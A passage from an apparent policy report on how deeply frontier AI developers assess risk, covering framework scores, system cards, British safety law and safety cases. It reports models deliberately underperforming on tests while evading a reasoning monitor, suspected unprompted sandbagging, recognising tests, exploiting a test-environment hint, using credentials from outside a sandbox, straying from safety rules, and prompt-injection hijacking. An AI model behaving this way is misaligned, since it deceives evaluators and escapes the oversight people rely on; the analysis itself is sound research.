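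The same document proves that the company had thought of the danger, which victims often struggle to prove. If the recorded reason was an upcoming launch date, that record could decide the case against the company. A detailed framework carries a similar risk for the company, because a victim can present it as the company's own view of what careful testing involves.

Good records should on balance help careful developers and hurt careless ones, which fits the law's purpose. But developers can't be sure in advance that they will look careful in hindsight, so their lawyers may advise staff to write less, or to send doubts through the legal department in the hope that attorney-client privilege will keep those doubts out of court. Either habit would deprive regulators and auditors of information they need to judge the depth of a risk assessment. SB 53 exempts the summaries that companies send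 to the state from public records requests, but that doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copies.

A legal duty to keep specified records would weaken the incentive to write nothing down, because a missing record would itself be a violation. The only records SB 53 requires companies to keep are the full versions of documents they redacted for publication. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers and their verifiers to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. Those materials might not include a scenario that the company dropped before the verifier arrived.

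## What companies' published assessments contain

The American state laws hold companies to their own frameworks, and most of those frameworks commit the companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies published after pledging to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

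### How the frameworks scored

The researchers, who work at SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 percent for a partial treatment with few details, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Company A in the earlier example, which promised 20 days of testing, would therefore score higher than Company B, which promised "testing suited to the model", although both stopped after ten days.

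The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. Anthropic ranks first largely because of governance, where it gets credit for having a senior officer in charge of its policy and for protecting staff who report breaches. On identification and analysis, the two groups that matter most for the depth of an assessment, OpenAI averages 30 percent, Meta 25 percent and Anthropic 23.5 percent.

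| What the framework should contain | Best score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All 0% |
| A process for discovering new kinds of risk | 10% | All 10% or less |
| The acceptable risk, as a probability and a severity | 10% | All 10% or less |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | 10% | All 10% or less |
| A justification that safeguards keep the risk within the accepted limit | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Half of the 12 score 10% or less |
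| How the company elicits a model's full capabilities | 90% (OpenAI) | Five score 0% |
| How often it tests | 100% (Anthropic) | Seven score 10% or less |

The leading companies explain how they test much better than they explain how they decide that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. It also sets no numerical target for its safeguards. OpenAI reported that instructions planted in outside content could hijack GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5 percent of test scenarios, with up to 15 attempts at each. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether that was a passing result.

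Some frameworks also tie the acceptable risk to what competitors do. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. This reasoning holds for one company, but if every company follows it, they can all lower their safeguards to match the least careful developer.

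The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately measured a young industry against ones with decades of practice. They argue that much of the gap is avoidable, because a company could score 54 percent by copying the best existing provision on every criterion. Companies also score higher for giving numerical risk estimates, which several of these researchers favour in their other work. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

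A bigger limitation is that Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promise. A company can score well for a clear threshold that is far too high, or badly despite careful testing if it never committed to that testing in writing. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, uses a wider range of evidence and gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while Stelling and colleagues give them 20 and 21 percent. The scores are also becoming outdated, because Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026.

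### What a reader needs to know about a test

System cards give a closer view of the actual assessments. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting test results in them, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), because companies often leave out what outsiders need to judge a test's quality. The standard covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. A companion paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. It adds that several developers already give more detail to bodies such as national AI safety institutes, and that publishing that detail would therefore mainly allow more experts to suggest improvements.

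The Astra system card, published in September 2026, describes how OpenAI used four sets of questions to judge whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the model's scores with "indicative thresholds" based on how human experts did.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score if refusals count as failures | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
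| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four thresholds. If refusals counted as failures, it would have passed only two. On the multiple-choice test, the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, which is also above the threshold.

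Martino Lena objected that OpenAI presented its treatment of refusals as a mere technical detail. But OpenAI published both sets of scores and the number of questions, so a reader can redo the calculation and disagree.

The human comparisons are less reliable. The threshold for the unpublished protocols is the 80th percentile among 12 scientists, so it depends on how one or two people performed. This would matter for a model that scored near the threshold, but it made little difference for Astra, which scored well above it and which OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology anyway.

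OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in an older test that it was retiring. The model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some earlier versions of the model inferred this from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". OpenAI found the flaw, which a table of scores would not have revealed, by reading transcripts of the test.

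### OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards compared

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 two months after Astra. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) summarises the main safety results, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and criticises the system card at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) |
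|---|---|---|
| Main hazards | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves AI, misaligned behaviour | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, misaligned behaviour |
| Examples of tests | 60 to 322 questions per novice biology test; 41 browser-engine vulnerabilities with five attempts each; over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Two biology exercises with 16 participants each; 1,829 known software vulnerabilities; over 1,800 attempts to tempt the model out of a sandbox |
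| Elicitation | Various prompts and tools; a version trained not to refuse for the hardest biology tests | Specialist teams worked with the model on long research tasks |
| Human comparison | Scores of 12 to 36 specialists on three biology tests | Graders' estimate of how long the work would take without the model |
| Outside evaluators | UK AISI, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan | UK AISI, METR, Frontier Design |
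| Stated uncertainty | Results are a lower bound; OpenAI would probably miss deliberate underperformance | The model suspects that it is being tested more often than other recent Claude models |
| Grounds for release | Stronger safeguards and better alignment results than the previous model | "Low" alignment risk; the earlier argument for safety still holds |

The two lists of hazards are similar, partly because both companies concentrate on what they know how to test. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI sets formal thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. It puts dangers that don't yet meet these conditions, such as long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance in tests ("sandbagging"), in a research category. The framework doesn't cover persuasion.

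Requiring a risk to be measurable means that the least understood hazards get the weakest commitments. OpenAI could fairly reply that a threshold is useless if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it, and it did test Astra for sandbagging. But the EU Code takes the opposite approach to persuasion, requiring every signatory, including OpenAI, to assess harmful manipulation, however immature the tests are.

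#### Two ways to test for biological risk

For the more severe level of biological risk, OpenAI set a numerical threshold for each test. In one test, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. It scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI says such thresholds are difficult to set, and it based this one on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

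Anthropic's exercises were closer to real research. In one of them, graders estimated that the submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for submissions made with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the teams' transcripts and reports showed lapses of judgment, such as overestimating how original an idea was. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have led to the opposite decision. The length of Anthropic's cards, which can exceed 200 pages, doesn't make up for leaving this out.

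Some of Anthropic's evidence is also weaker than it looks because it relies on participants' opinions of what they could have done without the model. In the two exercises, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. RAND's trial with novice hackers measured AI's effect by having half of the participants work without it.

OpenAI's approach makes its decision easier to predict, while Anthropic's probably shows more about what a skilled team could achieve. A company with enough time should use both and write down beforehand which results would change its decision.

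#### Tests that the model may not take seriously

The most troubling result in the Astra card makes many of the others less reliable. OpenAI told the model to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor had detected nearly all such mistakes by the previous model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect covert sandbagging reliably.

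Astra did this when instructed to, which doesn't prove that it would do so unprompted. But a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. The gap between 0.40 and 0.60 on the protein test may be less reassuring than it looks, because nobody knows how much of such a gap a model could create by deliberately underperforming. The EU Code requires companies to allow for this kind of uncertainty in their safety margins.

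Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 often identifies situations as possible tests, which makes it harder for Anthropic to predict how the model will behave in ordinary use. The company therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and research into the model's internal workings.

#### How much the outside evaluators could do

Readers can learn little about how thoroughly a model was tested from a list of respected evaluators. Few published assessments are as open about shallow testing as Astra's card, in which UK AISI stated that time constraints had limited the depth of its analysis. UK AISI examined whether Astra could evade monitoring but didn't complete its tests of the model as an agent, and it drew no conclusion about how well people can monitor the model overall.

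The timetable for Astra was tight. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra's cyber capabilities had reached the Critical level, and would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test them. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. If those evaluators began only in August, they had about 18 business days, slightly fewer than the 20 that the EU Code gives as an example of enough time.

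Outside tests can also contradict the company's own, and OpenAI has published such disagreements. OpenAI's tests of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed barely any improvement in biological capabilities. An outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, though differences between the tests could also explain the results. Publishing these disagreements goes beyond OpenAI's written commitments, since no company in the study by Stelling and colleagues promised to let outsiders report freely.

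#### Safe compared with what?

Both companies justified release partly by comparing the new model with an earlier one. OpenAI relied on evidence that Astra respected restrictions more often than its predecessor. Anthropic started from its previous argument about alignment risk and listed what had changed. It accepted that Mythos 5.2's greater capabilities weakened parts of the argument, but thought the conclusion still held because it had ample other support.

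This saves work and makes changes easy to find. Mowshowitz warns that a company may dismiss each small change and keep an argument long after it has stopped being convincing. The EU Code has a similar shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models, but it excludes models that beat their predecessor on the relevant benchmarks, as Mythos 5.2 did.

Anthropic's overall ratings are hard to compare over time. It rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as "very low". The summary of the card at first said "low", and Anthropic corrected it on 25 June. In September it gave Mythos 5.1 the higher rating of "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber tests. It also rated Mythos 5.2 "low". Yet Mythos 5, the model rated least risky, did worst when Anthropic tested how often each model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weak sandbox. The rate was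 39 percent for Mythos 5, 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. The ratings evidently reflect how much Anthropic knew at the time as well as how the models behave, so a reader needs the reasoning behind them.

### Late, missing and revised reports

Companies sometimes release a model without a model card. xAI did so with Grok 4 in July 2025, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues note. xAI's draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published in August 2025, omitted these thresholds.

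Other companies have argued that a particular release didn't need a model card yet, or at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later, explaining that the initial release was experimental. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because it did not consider it a frontier model. Both explanations depended on labels, "experimental" and "frontier", that the companies applied themselves. SB 53's compute threshold and release-day deadline leave companies less room to rely on such labels.

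A company that publishes no card may still have done the assessment. Much of the detail may be in the confidential Model Reports that companies send to the AI Office, so some companies' assessments may be much deeper than outside raters can tell. They may also be shallower, and only someone with access to the full reports can find out which is true.

Even a model card published on time can soon need correcting. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects AI to speed up its research by a specified amount. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic stated that using the model did not double its rate of progress, and it treated the threshold as not reached. The day after release, it told investors in an updated securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

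Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had already reached its own threshold. He cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a plausible range of 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate doesn't settle the matter, because it was for a newer internal model and its central value is below 2, but it makes a confident denial hard to defend. The policy also covers expected progress, so someone who read only the system card would have got the wrong answer about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

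Within a month, UK AISI also challenged OpenAI's claim that Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor. In research it published on 28 September 2026, Astra strayed from safety rules more often than the two earlier models, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, which draws on a report by the news agency AFP. The two organisations may have tested different situations. If so, OpenAI's results were accurate but covered too few situations to support such a general claim.

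The same article reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of an improved model, Astra 6.1. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety systems team, said that the model did not stay sufficiently within its permitted scope or report its work to users well enough. The cancellation is the best evidence that the assessment had some force. But companies normally have to publish a report only when they release a model, so most public assessments are ones that ended in approval. Researchers therefore have very few published examples that show how bad a result has to be before a company holds back a model.

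## British safety law: the duty to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment

Britain has no law requiring developers to assess a frontier model before releasing it, but it has long applied the kind of open-ended standard that the EU and the American states are only beginning to apply. Since 1993, British employers have had to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks their work creates, and in 2023 Parliament reused the phrase for social media and other online services.

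### The duty and the regulator's explanation

Regulation 3 of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 requires every employer to assess the risks to its employees and to anyone else its business might affect. The purpose is to identify the precautions the employer must take under safety law. The employer must review the assessment if there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid, or if the work changes significantly.

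An employer with five or more employees must record the significant findings of its risk assessment and any group of employees who are especially at risk. A smaller employer must still do the assessment but doesn't have to write it down. By contrast, California's SB 53 places no risk assessment duties on developers below its revenue threshold.

The regulations don't define "suitable and sufficient". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces them, explained the phrase in a code of practice, *Management of health and safety at work* (2000). The code had more legal force than the EU's Code of Practice for AI. An employer who followed it had done enough on the points it covered. If an employer was prosecuted and had not followed it, they had to prove that they had complied with the law in some other way. HSE replaced the code with shorter guidance in 2013, but the duty is still in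 force.

According to the code, the level of risk should determine how sophisticated the assessment is. A small business with few or simple hazards can rely on informed judgment and published guidance. In intermediate cases the employer may need specialists, for example to measure air quality. Large and hazardous sites, particularly those with complex or novel processes, need the most developed assessments, which may include numerical estimates of risk. An employer can begin with a rough assessment to set aside trivial risks and find where a fuller one is needed, much like the tiered testing that Mougan and colleagues propose for AI.

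Several of the code's other instructions would suit AI. Assessors should observe how people do the work, because this may differ from the manual. A developer that tests a chatbot but sells an agent makes the same mistake as an assessor who reads only the manual. The assessment should also state how long it is likely to remain valid, which would have helped anyone who relied on RAND's trial with novice hackers.

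Under the code, an employer must take reasonable steps, such as reading the trade press and asking competent people, to identify risks, but need not anticipate unforeseeable ones.

### Two assessments that courts found insufficient

In *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an employer's risk assessment was inadequate after a home carer in Glasgow slipped on an icy path on her way to a client and injured her wrist. The employer had assessed the risk of snow and ice and advised carers to wear suitable footwear. It had not considered attachments that help shoes grip on ice, although these were cheap and other employers already supplied them.

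The employer had identified and recorded the right hazard, but it failed because it did not ask what else could reduce the risk, which is the purpose of an assessment under regulation 3. An AI developer could fail in the same way if it tested a model thoroughly for cyber capabilities and then adopted its usual safeguards without considering any others.

In *Allison v London Underground* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that an employer ought to know about any hazard that a suitable and sufficient assessment would have revealed, even if the employer says it didn't know. A train driver had strained her hand by holding a control handle for long periods, and the company had not had a specialist properly assess the handle's design.

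This closes most of the gap left by the word "foreseeable" in SB 53. Under the reasoning in *Allison*, if a developer never looked for a hazard, a court would ask what a proper assessment would have found. The gap remains for hazards that even a good assessment would miss, and frontier models may well have some.

Both cases began when an injured employee sued. Parliament has since removed the right to sue for a breach of these regulations alone, although a poor assessment can still help to prove negligence. Otherwise enforcement depends on inspectors and criminal prosecutions.

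### Precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent

Once an employer has assessed a risk, it must decide how much to spend on reducing it. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect employees and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading case on these words, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), predates the Act. It followed the death of a miner, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides of an underground road secure.

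In a passage that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes, the court said the mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, in money, time or trouble. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test.) The owner is excused only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. As HSE explains it, an employer must therefore take a precaution even if the sacrifice is greater than the benefit, as long as the difference isn't gross.

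Suppose a chemical storage tank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year, and an explosion would kill 20 people living nearby. A new shut-off system would reduce that chance by 80 percent for 25 years, saving 0.4 lives on average (0.001 × 0.8 × 20 × 25). If the assessor values each life at £2.5 million, the benefit is £1 million. The system costs £3.5 million but saves the company £500,000 in maintenance. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE document, says the company should subtract such savings, so the net cost is £3 million.

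Under *Edwards*, a company would probably have to install a precaution that costs three times as much as the harm it prevents, whereas Learned Hand's formula for negligence would allow the company to leave it out.

HSE has never defined "gross" disproportion. Evidence at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s used cost-to-benefit multiples of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones, but these are only a guide. HSE says that the courts have given little guidance on what the test requires. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim that predates the 1974 Act, so it isn't a perfect authority for criminal cases. An open standard can evidently work for decades without a numerical threshold.

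### Why the burden of proof affects depth

The weighing exercise leads to very different answers if the estimate of the risk changes.

| Yearly chance of an explosion without the system | Benefit over 25 years | Net cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £1 million | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £100,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | £10,000 | 300 |

If a brief assessment shows only that the chance of harm is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, nobody can tell whether the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The result then depends on who has the burden of proof. According to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards* (2017), the mine owner could escape liability only by proving that the precaution was not reasonably practicable. Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the same burden on a defendant in a criminal trial.

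The company with the storage tank therefore has to install the system or find better evidence. If a deeper study costs £200,000 and might show that the chance is actually 1 in 100,000, the company has a good commercial reason to pay for it. The law doesn't prescribe how deep the assessment must go, but an employer that wants to avoid an expensive precaution needs an assessment good enough to justify leaving it out. A company that takes every sensible precaution can do much less analysis.

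The burden of proof also makes the written record valuable to the employer. In its code, HSE asked employers to record proof that they had made a suitable and sufficient assessment, often in enough detail to convince an inspector. American negligence law can give a company a reason to write less, but a British employer without a written record may be unable to defend itself. If the charge is that the assessment itself was inadequate, however, the prosecution still has to prove it.

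This approach would considerably change AI developers' incentives. Under SB 53, OpenAI could answer the Midas Project by saying that its tests had not shown long-range autonomy. Under a British burden of proof, OpenAI would have to show that the extra safeguards were grossly disproportionate to the risk, and indirect, inconclusive tests would do little to help it show that.

### The same words in the Online Safety Act

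The Online Safety Act 2023 applies the "suitable and sufficient" standard to companies more like AI developers. Search engines and services on which users share content must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content, and those that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children. Providers must assess the risks again before significantly changing a service's design or operation. The Act therefore requires risk assessment before deployment, though for a narrower set of hazards than the AI laws cover.

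The Act also requires a fuller record than the workplace regulations do. A provider has to write down how it carried out the assessment as well as what it found.

Ofcom, the regulator, recommends four steps for meeting the duty in its *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles*: understand the kinds of illegal content, assess the risk of harm from each, choose and record safety measures, and keep the assessment up to date. The steps resemble the EU Code's procedure for systemic risks, except that the provider doesn't have to show Ofcom that the remaining risk is acceptable before launching the service.

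Ofcom sets the depth of an assessment mainly through the evidence it expects providers to use. Every provider should consult "core" evidence, such as users' complaints and records of past incidents. Some should add "enhanced" evidence, such as product tests or the views of independent experts. According to Ofcom's *Children's Risk Assessment Guidance and Children's Risk Profiles*, providers need this evidence to ensure that an assessment is suitable and sufficient. In draft guidance reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Ofcom adds that what counts as "suitable and sufficient" depends on the size and nature of the service. In its *Draft user empowerment assessment guidance*, which covers another duty in the Act, Ofcom advises providers to consider more than one kind of enhanced evidence.

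The "risk profiles" named in the guidance titles are Ofcom's lists of features, such as livestreaming or direct messages, that tend to increase particular harms. Providers must take these profiles into account. This partly answers the objection that proportionate testing is circular, because the regulator supplies part of the starting estimate of risk. An AI regulator could, for example, publish a similar list of features that always call for demanding cyber tests, with the ability to run code near the top.

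#### What providers submitted

Resolver's *What Ofcom's Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments* reports that Ofcom, in its first-year review, was concerned that some providers had rated their own risks as low or negligible without enough evidence. Resolver sells services in this field and gains from making the job look hard, but the law firm Wiggin also describes an Ofcom report on common problems. Wiggin notes that the assessments behind the report came mostly from the largest or riskiest services. These companies can best afford a proper assessment, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the main explanation for the problems.

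The Molly Rose Foundation, which campaigns for online safety and suicide prevention, takes a harsher view. Its *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) argues that Ofcom has tacitly endorsed the ratings that most platforms gave themselves, although the evidence available at the time pointed the other way. Ofcom has criticised weak ratings publicly and could reply that this is not an endorsement. But the criticism was general, and a provider that hears nothing about its own rating will reasonably assume that the rating was good enough.

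To prevent this, Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. If it investigates a failed assessment and finds a serious risk that the provider has not dealt with, it can also require the provider to act as if the assessment had identified that risk. This second power suits shallow assessments better than a fine does, because the company gains nothing by having overlooked the danger, but it requires Ofcom to do the missing analysis itself.

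Ofcom penalises some providers before it considers the depth of their risk assessments. In October 2025, it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 after the site ignored requests for information, including one for a copy of its risk assessment.

Ofcom is also still revising the guidance, which it can do without Parliament amending the Act. It consulted on a new draft in March and April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications opened consultation on Draft Updated Risk Assessment Guidance*, 2026).

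### Parliament's proposals for frontier AI

Until recently, the government wanted most AI to be regulated where people use it. A minister repeated this position in April 2026 in reply to a question about independent safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two parliamentary committees have since rejected that position as insufficient.

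The more detailed proposal for frontier models is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of safety evidence before release, of any definition of acceptable risk, and of powers to obtain access to a model or stop its deployment. The UK AI Security Institute can test models only when developers cooperate.

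Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reports that the committee found companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims, give independent evaluators meaningful access, and undergo independent scrutiny of their assessments before deployment. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment, much as a significant change at work does under regulation 3.

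#### A duty to prevent harm

The committee also proposes a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. No developer of a general-purpose model could comply with such a duty if it were read literally, because some user will always do harm with the model. British lawmakers would normally add "so far as is reasonably practicable", which could bring in the gross disproportion test and put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer would then have to justify leaving out any safeguard it could afford. This would be much stricter than holding a company to its own framework.

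The committee recognises that such a duty would not be enough by itself. It lists four approaches to combine with the duty: targeted rules for known risks, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and international agreement.

#### A separate regulator, and limits set by ministers

A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, would enforce the rules. According to SCL, it could require independent verification, pause high-risk training or tests, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service. The power to pause training and tests would apply before release, the period that the EU procedure covers least well and in which the incidents of July 2026 happened.

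Separating the two bodies has a clear advantage, because companies may be franker with researchers who can't punish them. But the regulator would depend on the institute's expertise whenever a company disputed a technical finding, so the two could not be completely independent.

Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk is acceptable, using evidence from the institute. The EU Code and SB 53 both leave that decision largely to companies. Giving it to ministers fits Martino Lena's argument that the meaning of "safe" is partly a question of values. Ministers also want investment and economic growth, so their limits might not be strict, but the public would know what the limits were and who was responsible for them.

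Britain has a precedent for expressing such a limit as a number. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE proposed to treat the risk of a single industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. SB 53 also uses a figure of 50 people to define a catastrophe but doesn't set the probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

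#### The other committee and the government's response

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, goes further in some respects in its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to Mondaq's summary, the committee wants regulators to approve systems that pose a high risk to human rights before anyone provides or deploys them, and wants a ban on developing very powerful systems that might escape human control. It would also give the AI Security Institute a basis in law and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing. This testing would be compatible with the Commons committee's separate regulator, because the institute could run the tests while the regulator made the decisions.

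Prime Minister Andy Burnham has so far relied on requests to companies. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a point at which it could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute. He also called for international agreement on four principles, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. The institute will publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee that wrote the Commons report, welcomes the Prime Minister's adoption of many of its principles. These principles don't yet require companies to carry out any assessment.

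Any British law would also have limited reach. The Commons committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could keep a model off its own market, but it could not recall one whose weights were already public.

### What would carry over to AI

Most British employers never calculate whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. According to HSE's code, it is usually enough to follow the good practice set out in official guidance and industry standards. A warehouse operator, for example, can look up how to separate pedestrians from forklift trucks, because many past accidents have led to guidance on the subject.

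Frontier AI developers have much less established guidance to consult. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the AI Security Institute told the Prime Minister in a November letter that there was no reliable evidence that existing methods would be sufficient to control substantially more powerful systems. A company could therefore adopt the best safeguards in the industry and still not be safe.

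The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE's) *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves its detailed material on reasonable practicability for work that is too unusual to have established good practice, or that could end in disaster. Frontier AI meets both conditions. A regulator that followed HSE's approach would therefore expect the most demanding kind of assessment from every frontier developer, and would not let developers justify their practices by pointing out that everyone else does the same.

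The lack of accident records is a harder problem. Confirming with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one disaster in 5,000 years would take about 15,000 years of operation without an accident. Engineers at a chemical plant can instead estimate the rate by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and alarms, which have failed often enough for good statistics. An AI model has no parts of this kind, so Murray and colleagues had to rely partly on expert judgment.

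Without such data, the gross disproportion test can justify almost any answer. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs £100 billion. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard prevents £50 million of expected harm and is clearly worth buying. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, it prevents £5,000 of expected harm, and its cost is 2,000 times the benefit. Assessors using present methods can't reliably tell these two cases apart for a new hazard.

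A developer that couldn't show that the chance was tiny would still have to buy the safeguard, because it would bear the burden of proof. This seems right when the safeguard costs £10 million, but it is harder to accept when the only effective precaution is to keep a useful model off the market, since a developer can rarely prove that a poorly understood danger is negligible. A law based on the British test would need to specify how much proof is enough to release a model. British law already requires operators of nuclear plants and major chemical sites to set out their proof in advance, in a safety case.

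## Safety cases: requiring an argument that the model is safe

Several groups of researchers want developers of frontier models to write a safety case before release, as British nuclear and offshore operators do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

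In a safety case, the depth of the assessment depends on what the developer claims. One cheap benchmark may be enough to show that a model can't write working code, but showing that determined criminals can't get past its safeguards may take months of attempts by skilled people. The developer chooses the claim, but a reviewer can reject the case if the evidence doesn't support it.

### Where the method comes from

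*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) says other industries generally adopted them only after a major disaster. Its example is the Clapham Junction rail crash, which resulted from one faulty signal and a bad working practice that was probably widespread. The offshore safety case regulations of 1992 followed the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002.

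These regimes set a goal and let the operator decide how to reach it, much as the open standards in AI law do.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "lorries of up to 40 tonnes can cross this bridge safely". The evidence might be a test in which the bridge carried 60 tonnes. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, in this case that a bridge that held 60 tonnes should easily hold 40. The context sets the conditions, such as one lorry at a time and an inspection every year. A good case also lists and answers the doubts that would defeat the claim, such as corrosion since the test.

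*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names similar components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a template for AI cyber risk that put evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining how the evidence supported the claim.

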